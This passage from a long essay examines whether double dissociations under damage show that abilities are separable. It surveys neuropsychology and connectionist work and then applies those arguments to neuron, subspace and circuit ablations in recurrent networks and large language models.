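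Plaut and Shallice explain the two deficits by how much each type of word relies on the loop. A concrete word has many features, which drive the clean-up units strongly, so the loop can repair the word's meaning when the direct pathway produces it inaccurately. An abstract word has too few features for the loop to help much, so it depends more on the direct pathway. Damage to that pathway therefore harms abstract words more. Severe damage to the loop harms concrete words more, because the network can process many abstract words without the loop.

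Measurements of the undamaged network partly support this explanation. Most clean-up units were almost fully on or off for concrete words but tended to stay near the middle of their range for abstract words, which suggests that they contributed less. Plaut and Shallice had also expected activity before the loop took effect to reflect meaning better for abstract words than for concrete ones, but it reflected meaning better for concrete words.

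Both pathways process all forty words, both concrete and abstract, but training led the network to rely on them in different proportions. The network is an example of the case Davies describes, in which two parts serve both tasks to different degrees. It does have one division between concrete and abstract, in its features, where 67 describe concrete things and the other 31 mostly distinguish abstract words. But Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random, without regard to that division.

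### Shared parts and unequal demands

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, makes a similar argument using food allergies. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. This is a double dissociation, yet people do not have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. Two tasks could likewise share all their machinery except for one tiny component each, and damage to those components could produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation.

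A defender could reply that the double dissociation still detected a real separation, because the tiny components are separate parts. That is fair, but a defender who says this concedes that the result does not show how much of the mechanism behind the two capabilities is separate.

In another of Chater's examples, neither task has a component of its own. People usually stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures their right hand can no longer write on the board but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write on the board from a chair but cannot pick fruit. The tasks dissociate because each has a substitute for a different part.

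Chater objects to treating double dissociation as a general method for finding the parts of the mind, but does not conclude that damage is uninformative. Even a single dissociation can count strongly against a class of theories if no theory in that class can reproduce it. For example, some networks that use one route to read both real and made-up words have difficulty reproducing phonological dyslexia.

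Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asks what brain-damaged patients could reveal, even in principle, about how the mind is organized. He represents the mind as a diagram in which arrows lead from inputs to outputs, sometimes through modules. Damage deletes arrows or modules, and a patient loses an ability if any part of its path is missing. Glymour assumes that all healthy people have the same diagram and that every possible combination of damage eventually turns up in some patient.

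Suppose people can respond to a heard or written word either by saying it or by pointing to a picture. Each pairing of input and response is an ability, and one possible diagram routes all four abilities through a single central module. This diagram rules out a patient who has lost only the ability to say written words. If the patient can point to the right picture for a written word, the path from reading to the central module must be intact. If the patient can say a word after hearing it, the path from the module to speech must be intact too. No damaged path remains to explain the loss, so such a patient would refute the diagram.

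A double dissociation between saying heard words and pointing to pictures of written words would not refute a diagram in which both abilities depend on a central module. Damage to the path from hearing would abolish the first ability and spare the second, and damage to the path from reading would do the reverse. Glymour's analysis therefore considers all the combinations of spared and lost abilities that occur among patients. A researcher should choose a diagram that allows all of these combinations and as few others as possible. In an example with six candidate diagrams, this rule eventually leads to the right one, although the researcher may never know that it has. In other cases no amount of patient data is enough. For instance, it cannot show whether the paths to an output first pass through one more shared module.

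All of this assumes that damage either destroys a module or leaves it untouched. If damage can also weaken a module, the ability that places the greatest demands on it fails first. Suppose saying written words demands the most from the central module. Mild damage to that module would then abolish this ability alone, producing a patient the diagram had ruled out. Glymour considers identifying the diagram "hopeless" unless researchers already know how much each ability demands of each module. He advises gathering evidence about those demands rather than abandoning neuropsychology.

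Double dissociations can also fail to reveal divisions that exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* uses a case study of systematic damage to a simple electrical system to argue that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

### Double dissociations by chance

The scores for Plaut and Shallice's network are averages over 50 lesions, which hide how much the lesions differed. In 1995 Plaut examined the effects of individual lesions. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that damage to the connections from the letters mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to those from the meaning units to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. But random damage at either site could produce either deficit. This is a more serious problem for the traditional inference, which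 needs only one patient with each deficit, because two lesions at the same site could produce both deficits.

Malharin and colleagues tested whether this would also happen in a "flat" network with no intermediate or clean-up units. Their network has 51 units for letters and 113 for features of meaning. One set of connections runs from the letter units to the feature units, and another links the feature units to each other. They trained ten copies from different random starting points on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, and stopped training when the copies did equally well on both types. They then made ten duplicates of each copy and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random from each of these 100 "patients".

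Removing connections between letters and features usually hurt performance on abstract words more than on concrete words, but at every level of damage some of the 100 networks did worse on concrete words. Removing connections among the features hurt performance on concrete words more in almost every network. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, had found the same results with a version that received the sounds of words instead of their letters.

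The evidence for a double dissociation here is weaker than in Plaut and Shallice's network. Malharin and colleagues measured the distance between the features a network produced and the right ones, rather than counting correct words, and longer lists of features allow larger distances. If a damaged network produced no features, its distance from a word with 18 features would be √18, or about 4.2, but only about 2.2 from a word with five. Part of the deficit for concrete words could come from this difference in scale. They also compared concrete with abstract words within each network, which is not enough to exclude a single resource.

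Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, studied the role of chance on a larger scale. Their network had 200 hidden units between its input and output, and it learned to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They damaged one trained network in 1,065 different ways, removing a random 3% of its connections each time. Although every lesion was the same size, the scores for each type of word formed a rough bell curve. Some lesions did much more harm to irregular nouns than to regular verbs, while others did the opposite. A few improved the network's scores.

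Juola and Plunkett conclude that a double dissociation may consist of two cases from opposite tails of a bell curve. If the difference between two scores followed an exact bell curve, about 24 of the 1,065 lesions would fall more than two standard deviations above the average, and about 24 would fall more than two below it. Hospitals see many patients with head injuries and neuropsychologists tend to publish the striking cases, so neuropsychologists could find patients with opposite deficits even if a single system served both abilities.

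Some of the spread arises because the network had only 26 irregular nouns to learn and got 20 of them right before the damage, so each one counted for 5% of the adjusted score. Extreme cases were harder to find in the comparison between regular and irregular verbs, which has been central to debates about whether the mind has separate systems for rules and exceptions. Few lesions severely damaged regular verbs while largely sparing irregular ones.

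### Whether larger networks behave differently

Chater also contributed to the main reply to such demonstrations. In 1995 John Bullinaria and Chater reported that double dissociations disappear from distributed networks, in which many units share the processing, once the networks are large enough, leaving only single dissociations. Bullinaria explains why in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*.

In one of Bullinaria's networks for reading aloud, extra training on "dint" also improved the output for "tint", because both words need similar changes to the connections. Extra training on "pint" made the output for "tint" worse, and training on "comb" had little effect on it. A network therefore learns regular words sooner and more securely than irregular ones. It also learns frequent words sooner than rare ones.

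An output unit adds up contributions from many hidden units and gives the right answer if the sum is far enough from zero, with a threshold of 2.2 in Bullinaria's simulations. Suppose the sum is 10 for a regular word and 4 for an irregular one. In a large network, removing half the connections at random roughly halves both sums, to 5 and 2, so only the irregular word fails. The regular word fails once its sum drops below 22% of its original value, but the irregular word's sum is then below 0.88, so no amount of this damage makes the regular word fail while the irregular one is still correct.

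In a small network, a single contribution can be larger than the total. If a sum of 4 consists of 9, −7 and 2, removing the 9 changes it to −5 and reverses the answer. Which words the network gets wrong then depends on which connections happen to be removed, and dissociations can appear in either direction. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on one task and found that many contributions exceeded the total in the smaller network, but very few did in the larger one. He estimates that avoiding the problem takes tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

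If all contributions are equal and each has a 50% chance of removal, half of the sum remains on average. The standard deviation is 16 percentage points with ten contributions but only 1.6 with 1,000, which is too small to produce many striking cases.

This could also explain the results from the flat network, although Malharin and colleagues do not discuss the possibility. The network has one input unit for each letter in each position, and no word has more than four letters, so each feature receives input from at most four active letter units. Losing one of those connections can make a large difference, and damage to them produced deficits in both directions. Damage to the connections between each feature and the other 112 produced less variable results and almost always the same deficit.

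It is less clear whether Juola and Plunkett's network was too small. It had 200 hidden units but far more to learn than Bullinaria's. Juola and Plunkett damaged it early in training, when it performed relatively poorly, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. Many of its sums may have been close to their thresholds.

The average results in Plaut and Shallice's network came from a difference between two pathways, not from the network's size. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria argues that the pathways contribute to the two types of word to different degrees, so damage to each produces its own single dissociation. He accepts that the pathways are not modules in the conventional sense. He sees no conflict with his own findings, and considers the disagreement with Plaut to be about whether to use the word "module". But the disagreement matters to someone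 who wants to know whether one ability can work without the other's machinery, because both types of word use both pathways, even though the pathways are different parts.

Bullinaria also found an exception to the rule that he and Chater had proposed. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, presenting the irregular items about 30 times as often, which roughly compensated for their irregularity. Light damage then harmed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones, at rates that depended on whether he removed hidden units or connections. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, he obtained a double dissociation, with regular items doing better under one lesion and irregular items under the other. The proof about single resources does not rule this out, because removing hidden units and removing connections are not two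 amounts of the same damage.

The balance between the two factors has to be fairly exact, and Bullinaria asks whether it is unnatural. But he points out that irregular words in real languages tend to be common, since speakers gradually make rare ones regular or stop using them. He also accepts that distributed systems are not the only alternative to modules. For example, damage to different places in the visual cortex causes blindness in different parts of the visual field, although there is no natural boundary between those places. Researchers still disagree about how often real systems meet such conditions, and Bullinaria says that a failure to find counterexamples is never conclusive.

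### When the experimenter chooses the lesion

These arguments concern brain injuries and small networks with mostly random damage. Applying them to ablations in large language models is an extrapolation, and some carry over better than others.

The argument from chance is much weaker for neural networks than for patients. Juola and Plunkett observe that researchers can damage the same network repeatedly to find the average effect, which is impossible with patients. In a language model, researchers can ablate many random sets of components, each the same size as the set they chose, and measure how much the results vary. If the chosen ablation has an effect far outside that range, random variation in damage does not explain it.

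Choosing the components creates a different problem, because researchers usually select neurons that have large effects on a task and so deliberately pick extreme cases. Juola and Plunkett remark that chance differences could arise between any groups of words, even "words with even parity". Researchers could check for this in language models by dividing a set of prompts into two arbitrary groups, selecting neurons for each group in the usual way and testing the ablations on new prompts. If the two groups still dissociate, the procedure can produce dissociations between groups that do not correspond to different abilities. Han and colleagues ablated neurons for four kinds of reasoning, and their results are less open to this objection because they selected neurons using one task and measured the damage on others.

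Bullinaria's argument from size is less reassuring about chosen lesions than about random ones. It relies on random damage shrinking every sum by about the same proportion, which a chosen lesion need not do, however large the network. In an invented network of 1,000 units, every unit serves both ability A and ability B. Half of the units contribute 0.02 to A and 0.01 to B, and the other half contribute 0.01 to A and 0.02 to B. Each ability works as long as the contributions to it sum to at least 7.

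| Units removed | Sum for A | Sum for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | Both work |
| 500 at random | about 7.5 | about 7.5 | Both work |
| The 500 that contribute more to A | 5 | 10 | Only B works |
| The 500 that contribute more to B | 10 | 5 | Only A works |

Random damage to this network almost never separates the two abilities, but researchers who rank its units by their effects will separate them every time. When they choose units this way, the probability in Davies's calculation of a double dissociation without separate parts would be close to 1 instead of 0.001. Finding a double dissociation would therefore hardly change the odds that the abilities have separate parts.

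Neural network researchers can look for this problem in ways that neuropsychologists cannot. In the invented network, B still gives all the right answers after the first selective ablation, but its sum has fallen from 15 to 10. If B used none of the removed units, the sum would have stayed at 15. In a language model, researchers can similarly check whether the ablation reduces the model's preference for the right answer on the spared task, even if accuracy is unchanged. They can also enlarge the ablation gradually to see how much damage each ability tolerates, which is the kind of evidence about demands that Glymour wanted.

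Repeating the experiment does not solve the problem of substitutes. If another part of the model takes over whenever researchers ablate a component that B normally uses, B will survive every time, just as Chater's fruit picker can always use the left hand.

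## The view that the answer depends on the unit and the measure

Researchers must decide what counts as a part of a system before they can damage one. A stroke destroys brain tissue, Juola and Plunkett deleted connections, and someone with full access to a network's activations can also delete a direction that spans many neurons. On the third view, a network can have separate parts for two abilities at one of these levels and not at another, so asking whether the abilities are separable only makes sense once someone has specified which units to remove and which score to measure.

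### Two neurons, two quantities

Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, a and b, and stores them in two neurons like this:

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2

neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2

Later layers recover a by adding the two neurons' activations and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's and dividing by √2. Ability A is telling whether a is positive, and ability B is telling whether b is positive.

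Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1 at random. If researchers set neuron 1 to zero, the later layers read (a − b)/2 in place of a and (b − a)/2 in place of b. When the signs of a and b differ, both readings are still correct. When the signs match, both readings are zero and accuracy drops to chance, which is 50%. Overall accuracy on both abilities therefore falls from 100% to 75%. Zeroing neuron 2 lowers accuracy by the same amount.

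Projecting out a direction, by contrast, can delete a or b alone. The activation's component along (1, 1)/√2 equals a, and its component along (1, −1)/√2 equals b, so removing either direction deletes one and leaves the other unchanged.

| Removed | A, if a = ±1 | B, if a = ±1 | A, if a = ±3 | B, if a = ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
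| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The first two columns of figures show a double dissociation between directions but none between neurons, in the same network. The last two columns show why the measure matters as well. In these columns, a is always 3 or −3, while b is still 1 or −1. Zeroing a neuron shifts the readings of a and b by equal amounts, but a reading that started at 3 can shift that far without changing sign. A researcher who scored accuracy would therefore conclude that both neurons serve B and neither serves A, but would find equal damage to A and B by measuring how far the readings moved.

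The AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this arrangement as one of three ways a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, along directions that are nearly perpendicular. The two-neuron network has enough neurons for its quantities, but the quantities lie at an angle to the neurons, so the mixed neurons are no evidence that A and B are entangled.

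### A search at three levels

In October 2026 Saha, Bergen and Khosla turned this idea into a test, in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply a network's activation h by a matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The block z_A should hold what the network needs for task A, z_B what it needs for task B, and z_res everything else. Ablating A means setting z_A to zero and converting the result back into an ordinary activation with the inverse of Q.

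The levels of the test differ in which maps Q can be. If Q can only reorder the neurons (a permutation), each neuron belongs to one block, and the test is whether the tasks use different neurons. If Q can also rotate the activation space (an orthogonal map), the blocks can be made of directions that combine neurons, such as (1, 1)/√2. The loosest level allows any invertible linear map within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space, so Q can also separate directions that are not perpendicular. Each level allows all the maps that the stricter levels allow. The strictest level at which the separation succeeds describes how the network arranges the two tasks.

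Saha and colleagues score each attempt with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Each Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on the task the ablation was meant to impair, and each Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop on the task it was meant to spare. The index subtracts the larger collateral drop from the smaller intended drop, so a selective ablation cannot compensate for an unselective one. In one experiment the intended drops averaged 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the collateral drops 3.6 and 2.6, so the index for those averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. A positive index also means that accuracy on each task fell more under the ablation meant to impair it than under the other, which a single shared resource of the kind Shallice described cannot explain.

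The test was applied to recurrent networks of 256 units each, which process an input step by step. Every network had learned 11 small tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with animals and people. In one task, the network must respond in the direction opposite a stimulus. In another, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. These two tasks share no computational requirements.

Some of the networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. In softplus networks, 74% of units varied much more during one of the two tasks than during the other. In tanh networks, only 30% did. Yang and colleagues had concluded in 2019 for this reason that tanh networks lack modular structure.

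| How Q divides the activation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by which task they vary with | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Neurons, after a search for the best assignment | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after any permitted linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks show a double dissociation at every level. In the tanh networks, zeroing the neurons that seemed to belong to one task harmed the other too much to show a double dissociation, but rotating the space first revealed a clear one, though weaker than in the softplus networks. An answer counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so random answers would be right about 20% of the time. The intact networks score above 95%, so a complete double dissociation would have an index of roughly 0.75 to 0.8 if the damaged networks answer at random. Only the softplus networks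 come close to that.

A second kind of network needed the loosest level. It received noisy evidence about motion and colour together, along with a cue telling it which to judge. Neither reassigning neurons nor rotating the space gave an index much above zero for any subspace size Saha and colleagues tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions, so those two methods alone would have suggested that the judgements were inseparable. A linear map did give an index well above zero. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, close to chance for two answers, and left accuracy on colour at 84%.

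### Whether the search creates the dissociation

A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 independent angles. With so much freedom, a search might find a pair of subspaces that dissociate almost any two tasks. Saha and colleagues also chose the lesion partly for its tendency to dissociate. Every 100 rounds of training, they scored the current map on a rough stand-in for the index, and at the end they kept the version that scored best. They measured the final effect on new trials, which guards against a map that works only by luck on particular trials, but not against a method that favours dissociations in general.

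The most informative control was a failed attempt to separate pairs of tasks that share a computation. The researchers ran the same procedure on these pairs with every subspace size and every limit on stretching, and reported the highest index they could get.

| Pair of tasks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction, and stronger of two stimuli | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| Stronger of two stimuli, with and without a delay | 0.052 | 0.000 |
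| Stronger of two stimuli, with and without distracting stimuli to ignore | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The freedom was the same in all three rows, so freedom alone does not produce the first row.

Two more controls used ten of the networks that judged motion and colour. In these networks the learned maps averaged 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. The shuffled-answer control is easy to pass, because the activations don't predict shuffled answers, so there is no reason to expect a subspace fitted to them to matter for either judgement. A harder control would fit the maps to real answers for two arbitrary halves of a single task, such as stimuli on the left and stimuli on the right.

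None of these controls accounts for unequal demands. In the invented network of 1,000 units that all serve both abilities, the search could find a high index without any rotation, because removing the right 500 units abolishes either ability without abolishing the other. The controls show that the subspaces reflect something in the network, but they don't show whether each subspace contributes to only one task.

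When Saha and colleagues removed only the residual block, which lies outside the two subspaces, from the motion and colour networks, accuracy fell from 87% to 72% on both judgements. They conclude that this block holds information that is either shared between the tasks or redundant. If it is shared, the two judgements resemble Chater's tasks that each have their own component and share the rest.

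### Information that a subspace holds and a task does not need

Saha and colleagues searched large pretrained models for subspaces of content and style in vision models, and of syntax and meaning in language models. Their abstract describes these pairs as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the experiments in the main text measure retrieval. The researchers find a sentence's nearest neighbours within one subspace and count how many share its grammar or its meaning.

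GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, shows the same progression as the tanh networks. The score below is the share of the intended subspace's success that the other subspace fails to match. It is 0 when both subspaces find the right sentence equally often, and 1 when only the intended one ever does.

| Map | Advantage of the syntax subspace on grammar | Advantage of the meaning subspace on meaning |
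|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Any permitted linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

After a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace of Swin-Base, a vision model, shared an image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. They did so 7 times as often after a rotation and about equally often after a reordering. ResNets, an older family of vision models, were the main exception, with weak results for style under all three transformations.

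The appendix adds retrieval tests, including images of cats with the texture of elephant skin, and a control in which random labels gave scores near chance. It contains no experiment in which removing a subspace makes a vision or language model fail at a task. Saha and colleagues propose such an experiment as the next step, for example removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can still recognise objects.

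In their own recurrent networks, they used linear regression to find the single axis that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, which accounted for 77% of the variance. The corresponding axis for colour accounted for 76% and was almost perpendicular to the first, so by a retrieval-like standard the two signals were very well separated. Yet removing either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the axis for the cue also had no meaningful effect, even though it predicted the cue almost perfectly. The networks held the information along those axes but did not depend on them. The results for syntax and meaning therefore concern where GPT-2 XL holds information and leave open what it would lose if that information were removed.

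### The same parts, or the same work

Researchers who agree on the kind of unit can still disagree about how to compare two sets of units. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared circuits in two ways and got different answers. They were testing a proposal by Mahowald and colleagues, who distinguish formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or understand people). Many neuroscientists believe that in the human brain, a language network handles formal competence and other regions handle much of functional competence.

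Hanna and colleagues studied five formal and five functional tasks in five language models. One formal task was subject-verb agreement, and one functional task was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. They found a circuit for every task in every model, usually made up of no more than 5% of the model.

The first measure was overlap, the share of connections that two circuits have in common. A model organised like the brain should have formal circuits that overlap heavily with each other and little with functional ones. The formal circuits did overlap little with functional ones, but they also overlapped little with each other, so by this measure the models have no unified language network.

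The expected division appeared on the second measure, which was whether a circuit found for one task could perform another. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did better on other functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues suggest that formal tasks draw on a broad pool of mechanisms, and that several mechanisms in the pool can solve some of the tasks. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, concluded in its summary only that shared mechanisms may exist.

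Two invented cases show that the overlap between two circuits doesn't determine whether each can do the other's task. In the first, a model has two routes for deciding whether a subject is plural, and either is enough. The search for small circuits keeps one route for one task and the other route for a second task. The overlap is zero, yet each circuit can do the other's task. In the second case, two circuits of 100 connections share 90, so their overlap is 90 out of 110, or 82%. But if one of the ten remaining connections in each circuit is the only path to the right answer for its task, neither circuit can do the other's task.

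Overlap between circuits helps show whether two abilities use different parts of a network, and cross-task performance helps show whether those parts do interchangeable work. Someone planning to delete a circuit needs to know both, and also whether the network has a spare route outside it. Kisako and colleagues' agreement circuit helped about as much with arithmetic as with a language task, which is a reason not to expect abilities to separate cleanly even when measured by cross-task performance.

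In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected units in a third way, borrowed from brain imaging. Neuroscientists locate the language network by finding regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied that contrast to 18 language models and ablated the units it picked out. This drastically reduced performance on language tasks, whereas ablating random units did not. They then tried the contrasts that neuroscientists use for reasoning and for understanding other people. Some models had specialised units for these abilities, but the models differed substantially.

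Those results may be mixed because some models don't keep reasoning separate from their other abilities, or because they do so along directions that a search for selective units would miss. Like Han and colleagues' paired prompts, a contrast also misses whatever its two conditions have in common, because the shared part cancels out. Brain imaging studies use this deliberately to exclude regions that merely process letters or sounds.

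### Whether most neurons have one main job

Many researchers believed that a network's abilities usually don't line up with individual neurons, which would make ablating neurons a poor way to look for them. They trained sparse autoencoders to find better units. Several papers from 2026 argue that these researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of features as those of a sparse autoencoder.

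The boldest claim comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. The estimates come from preliminary audits by Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, who do not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. Many jobs have offshoots. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", and during training it grew to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

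Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting, and on what counts as one thing. It also depends on counting poles rather than neurons. A neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative has two poles with one job each, but setting it to zero removes both jobs. So the 90% can't be read directly as the share of neurons that a researcher could ablate without harming something unrelated.

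Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron's role by what drives it and how later parts of the network use its output. In another Qwen model, they found that most neurons have a single role or one role that far outweighs the rest. They describe some others as "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they have several unrelated roles.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds the same vector to the network's running total, multiplied by its current activation.

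One of their examples shows why this does not settle whether two abilities are separable. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John", which helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one job if judged by its output, but at least two if judged by the knowledge it supports. Ablating it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools might therefore also weaken its knowledge of the Bible. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning, including that it fires on a coherent set of inputs and plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another, as the "John" neuron seems to.

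Conversely, one ability uses many neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons they studied while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but a small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 models need per word or word fragment to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

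Those numbers allow considerable overlap. If two words in the largest Gemma 3 model each used an independently drawn set of 286,000 neurons, the sets would still share 21.5% of their members, or about 61,000 neurons. Each shared neuron could have one clear function and still be used for both words. Neurons with clear functions make it easier to find out what two abilities share, but they don't reduce the overlap.

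The late-2026 findings and the language results of Saha and colleagues can both be true of one model, because the two groups studied different lists of numbers. Saha and colleagues used the output of a whole layer, and found no division of single coordinates that separated syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL. The late-2026 claims about single jobs concern neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, where the nonlinear step favours one concept per neuron. There is much less reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates of a layer's output. A researcher who ablates "neurons" should therefore say which list they belong to.

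### Common ground with the other two views

Supporters of double dissociation can keep most of their argument if they specify the unit. The subspaces in the tanh networks existed before anyone looked for them, and the search failed when the tasks shared a computation. Because the levels are nested, a double dissociation between sets of neurons is also one between subspaces, so a positive result at the strictest level establishes the most. Failing to separate two abilities by neurons is only weak evidence that directions cannot separate them. Failing after a thorough search through linear maps is much stronger evidence that the abilities are inseparable, though the search may have missed a solution or the separation may be nonlinear.

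At the resolution of a brain scanner, neuroscientists have not found reliably separate places for grammar and word meaning within the language network. The two could still be separate as directions in the activity of the same neurons. Brain damage cannot remove a direction and spare the neurons that carry it, so no patient could have shown whether they are.

The critics are right that a pattern of damage does not identify one correct list of parts. Whether the tanh networks have separate parts for two tasks depends on the map, and whether Hanna and colleagues' models have a language system depends on the comparison. The more units and measures researchers try, the more likely they are to find some combination that shows a dissociation. Naming the unit afterwards doesn't solve this problem. Researchers would need to choose it in advance or report every combination they tried, including those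 that failed.

The choice of level should depend on the goal. An engineer who can edit activations while a model runs could remove dangerous knowledge by editing a subspace, even if every neuron is also used for something harmless. If the engineer can only delete neurons before releasing the model, the dangerous knowledge and the harmless capabilities need to use different neurons, which they would not in a network like the tanh ones.

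## What a separability claim says would happen under other conditions

If an engineer deletes a model's agreement neurons and its arithmetic stays intact, the result shows the effect of only one change. The claim that arithmetic can survive without agreement is a broader counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if things were different, and a model could lack agreement in many ways. The neurons could output zero, their average, or whatever they output for another sentence. They could do nothing while another source supplies the information they normally pass on. Or the model could lack them because it never learned agreement. Arithmetic might survive some of these changes and not others.

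Patching has the same limitation because it tests only what differs between the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses two kinds of altered prompt. One changes the symbol of the correct answer, and the other changes its content. If the correct answer is "B. Paris", patching a component that carries only the letter would have an effect when the altered prompt moves Paris to C, but not when it puts a different correct answer at B.

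### Working alone and failing alone

The philosopher Vincent Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, distinguishes a system's workings from its uses. Its workings are the operations it performs, such as putting items in order, and its uses are the abilities that need those operations, such as speech. A system S is functionally independent of another system O, with respect to a working W, if and only if:

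1. S performs W, and
2. S could perform W even if no part of O performed any workings.

The second condition is a counterfactual. It means that S has the right machinery and would perform W if it received the right information another way.

One of Bergeron's examples is Broca's area, which seems to sequence both speech and actions such as handling objects. In speech, it works on the sounds of words, which another region, the superior temporal sulcus, stores and processes. Damage to the sulcus would disrupt what Broca's area contributes to speech, so the two regions are not dissociable for speech. But Broca's area could still put sounds in order if they came from elsewhere, and it could still sequence movements using information from motor areas.

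Bergeron gives another example, the computer model of reading aloud by Coltheart and colleagues. The part that recognises letters and the part that stores whole written words send activity to each other. Partly recognised letters activate words that contain them, and those words reinforce their letters, which could explain why people recognise a letter more easily inside a word. Damage to the word store therefore impairs letter recognition. But each part has its own machinery and would work if something else supplied its inputs, so Bergeron counts them as functionally independent.

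Two abilities can also dissociate without being functionally independent. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces but not objects, and others lose the ability to recognise objects but not faces, yet both abilities rely on the same early stages of vision. If the whole object system stopped working, those early stages would stop too, and face recognition would fail. Systems that share parts can therefore be dissociable but not functionally independent. Neither property implies the other, so a double dissociation between two abilities does not show that either could work if the whole system behind the other stopped working.

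The condition also suits components better than whole capabilities. In a language model, arithmetic and grammatical agreement both need the first step, which turns words into activations, and the last, which turns activations into probabilities. If those steps count as part of both abilities, neither is functionally independent of the other, whatever an ablation shows. Someone who claims functional independence therefore has to say which parts belong to each ability and which belong to neither.

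Suppose one attention head and one neuron handle subject-verb agreement in English. For a plural subject, the head sends the neuron a value of 2, and the neuron responds to positive values by promoting "are". Ablating the head reduces this input to 0, and the neuron no longer promotes "are". To test whether the neuron can work without the head, a researcher could keep the head ablated and set the neuron's input to 2. If the neuron promotes "are" again, it is functionally independent of the head. The researcher has to restore the neuron's usual input, because inserting something that favours "are" directly would bypass the neuron instead of testing it.

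### Two other conditions for a separate part

Bergeron adapted his condition from the philosopher Jack Lyons. In 2001, Lyons called a system isolable with respect to a task if it performs the task and could do so even if nothing else computed any cognitive functions. Functional independence is independence from one other system rather than from everything around it.

To test isolability in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, researchers would supply a circuit's inputs and silence everything else. Kisako and colleagues ran a similar test, but theirs is easier to pass. They kept one circuit and gave the rest of the network activity from a corrupted prompt, so the rest could still supply whatever that prompt had in common with the original.

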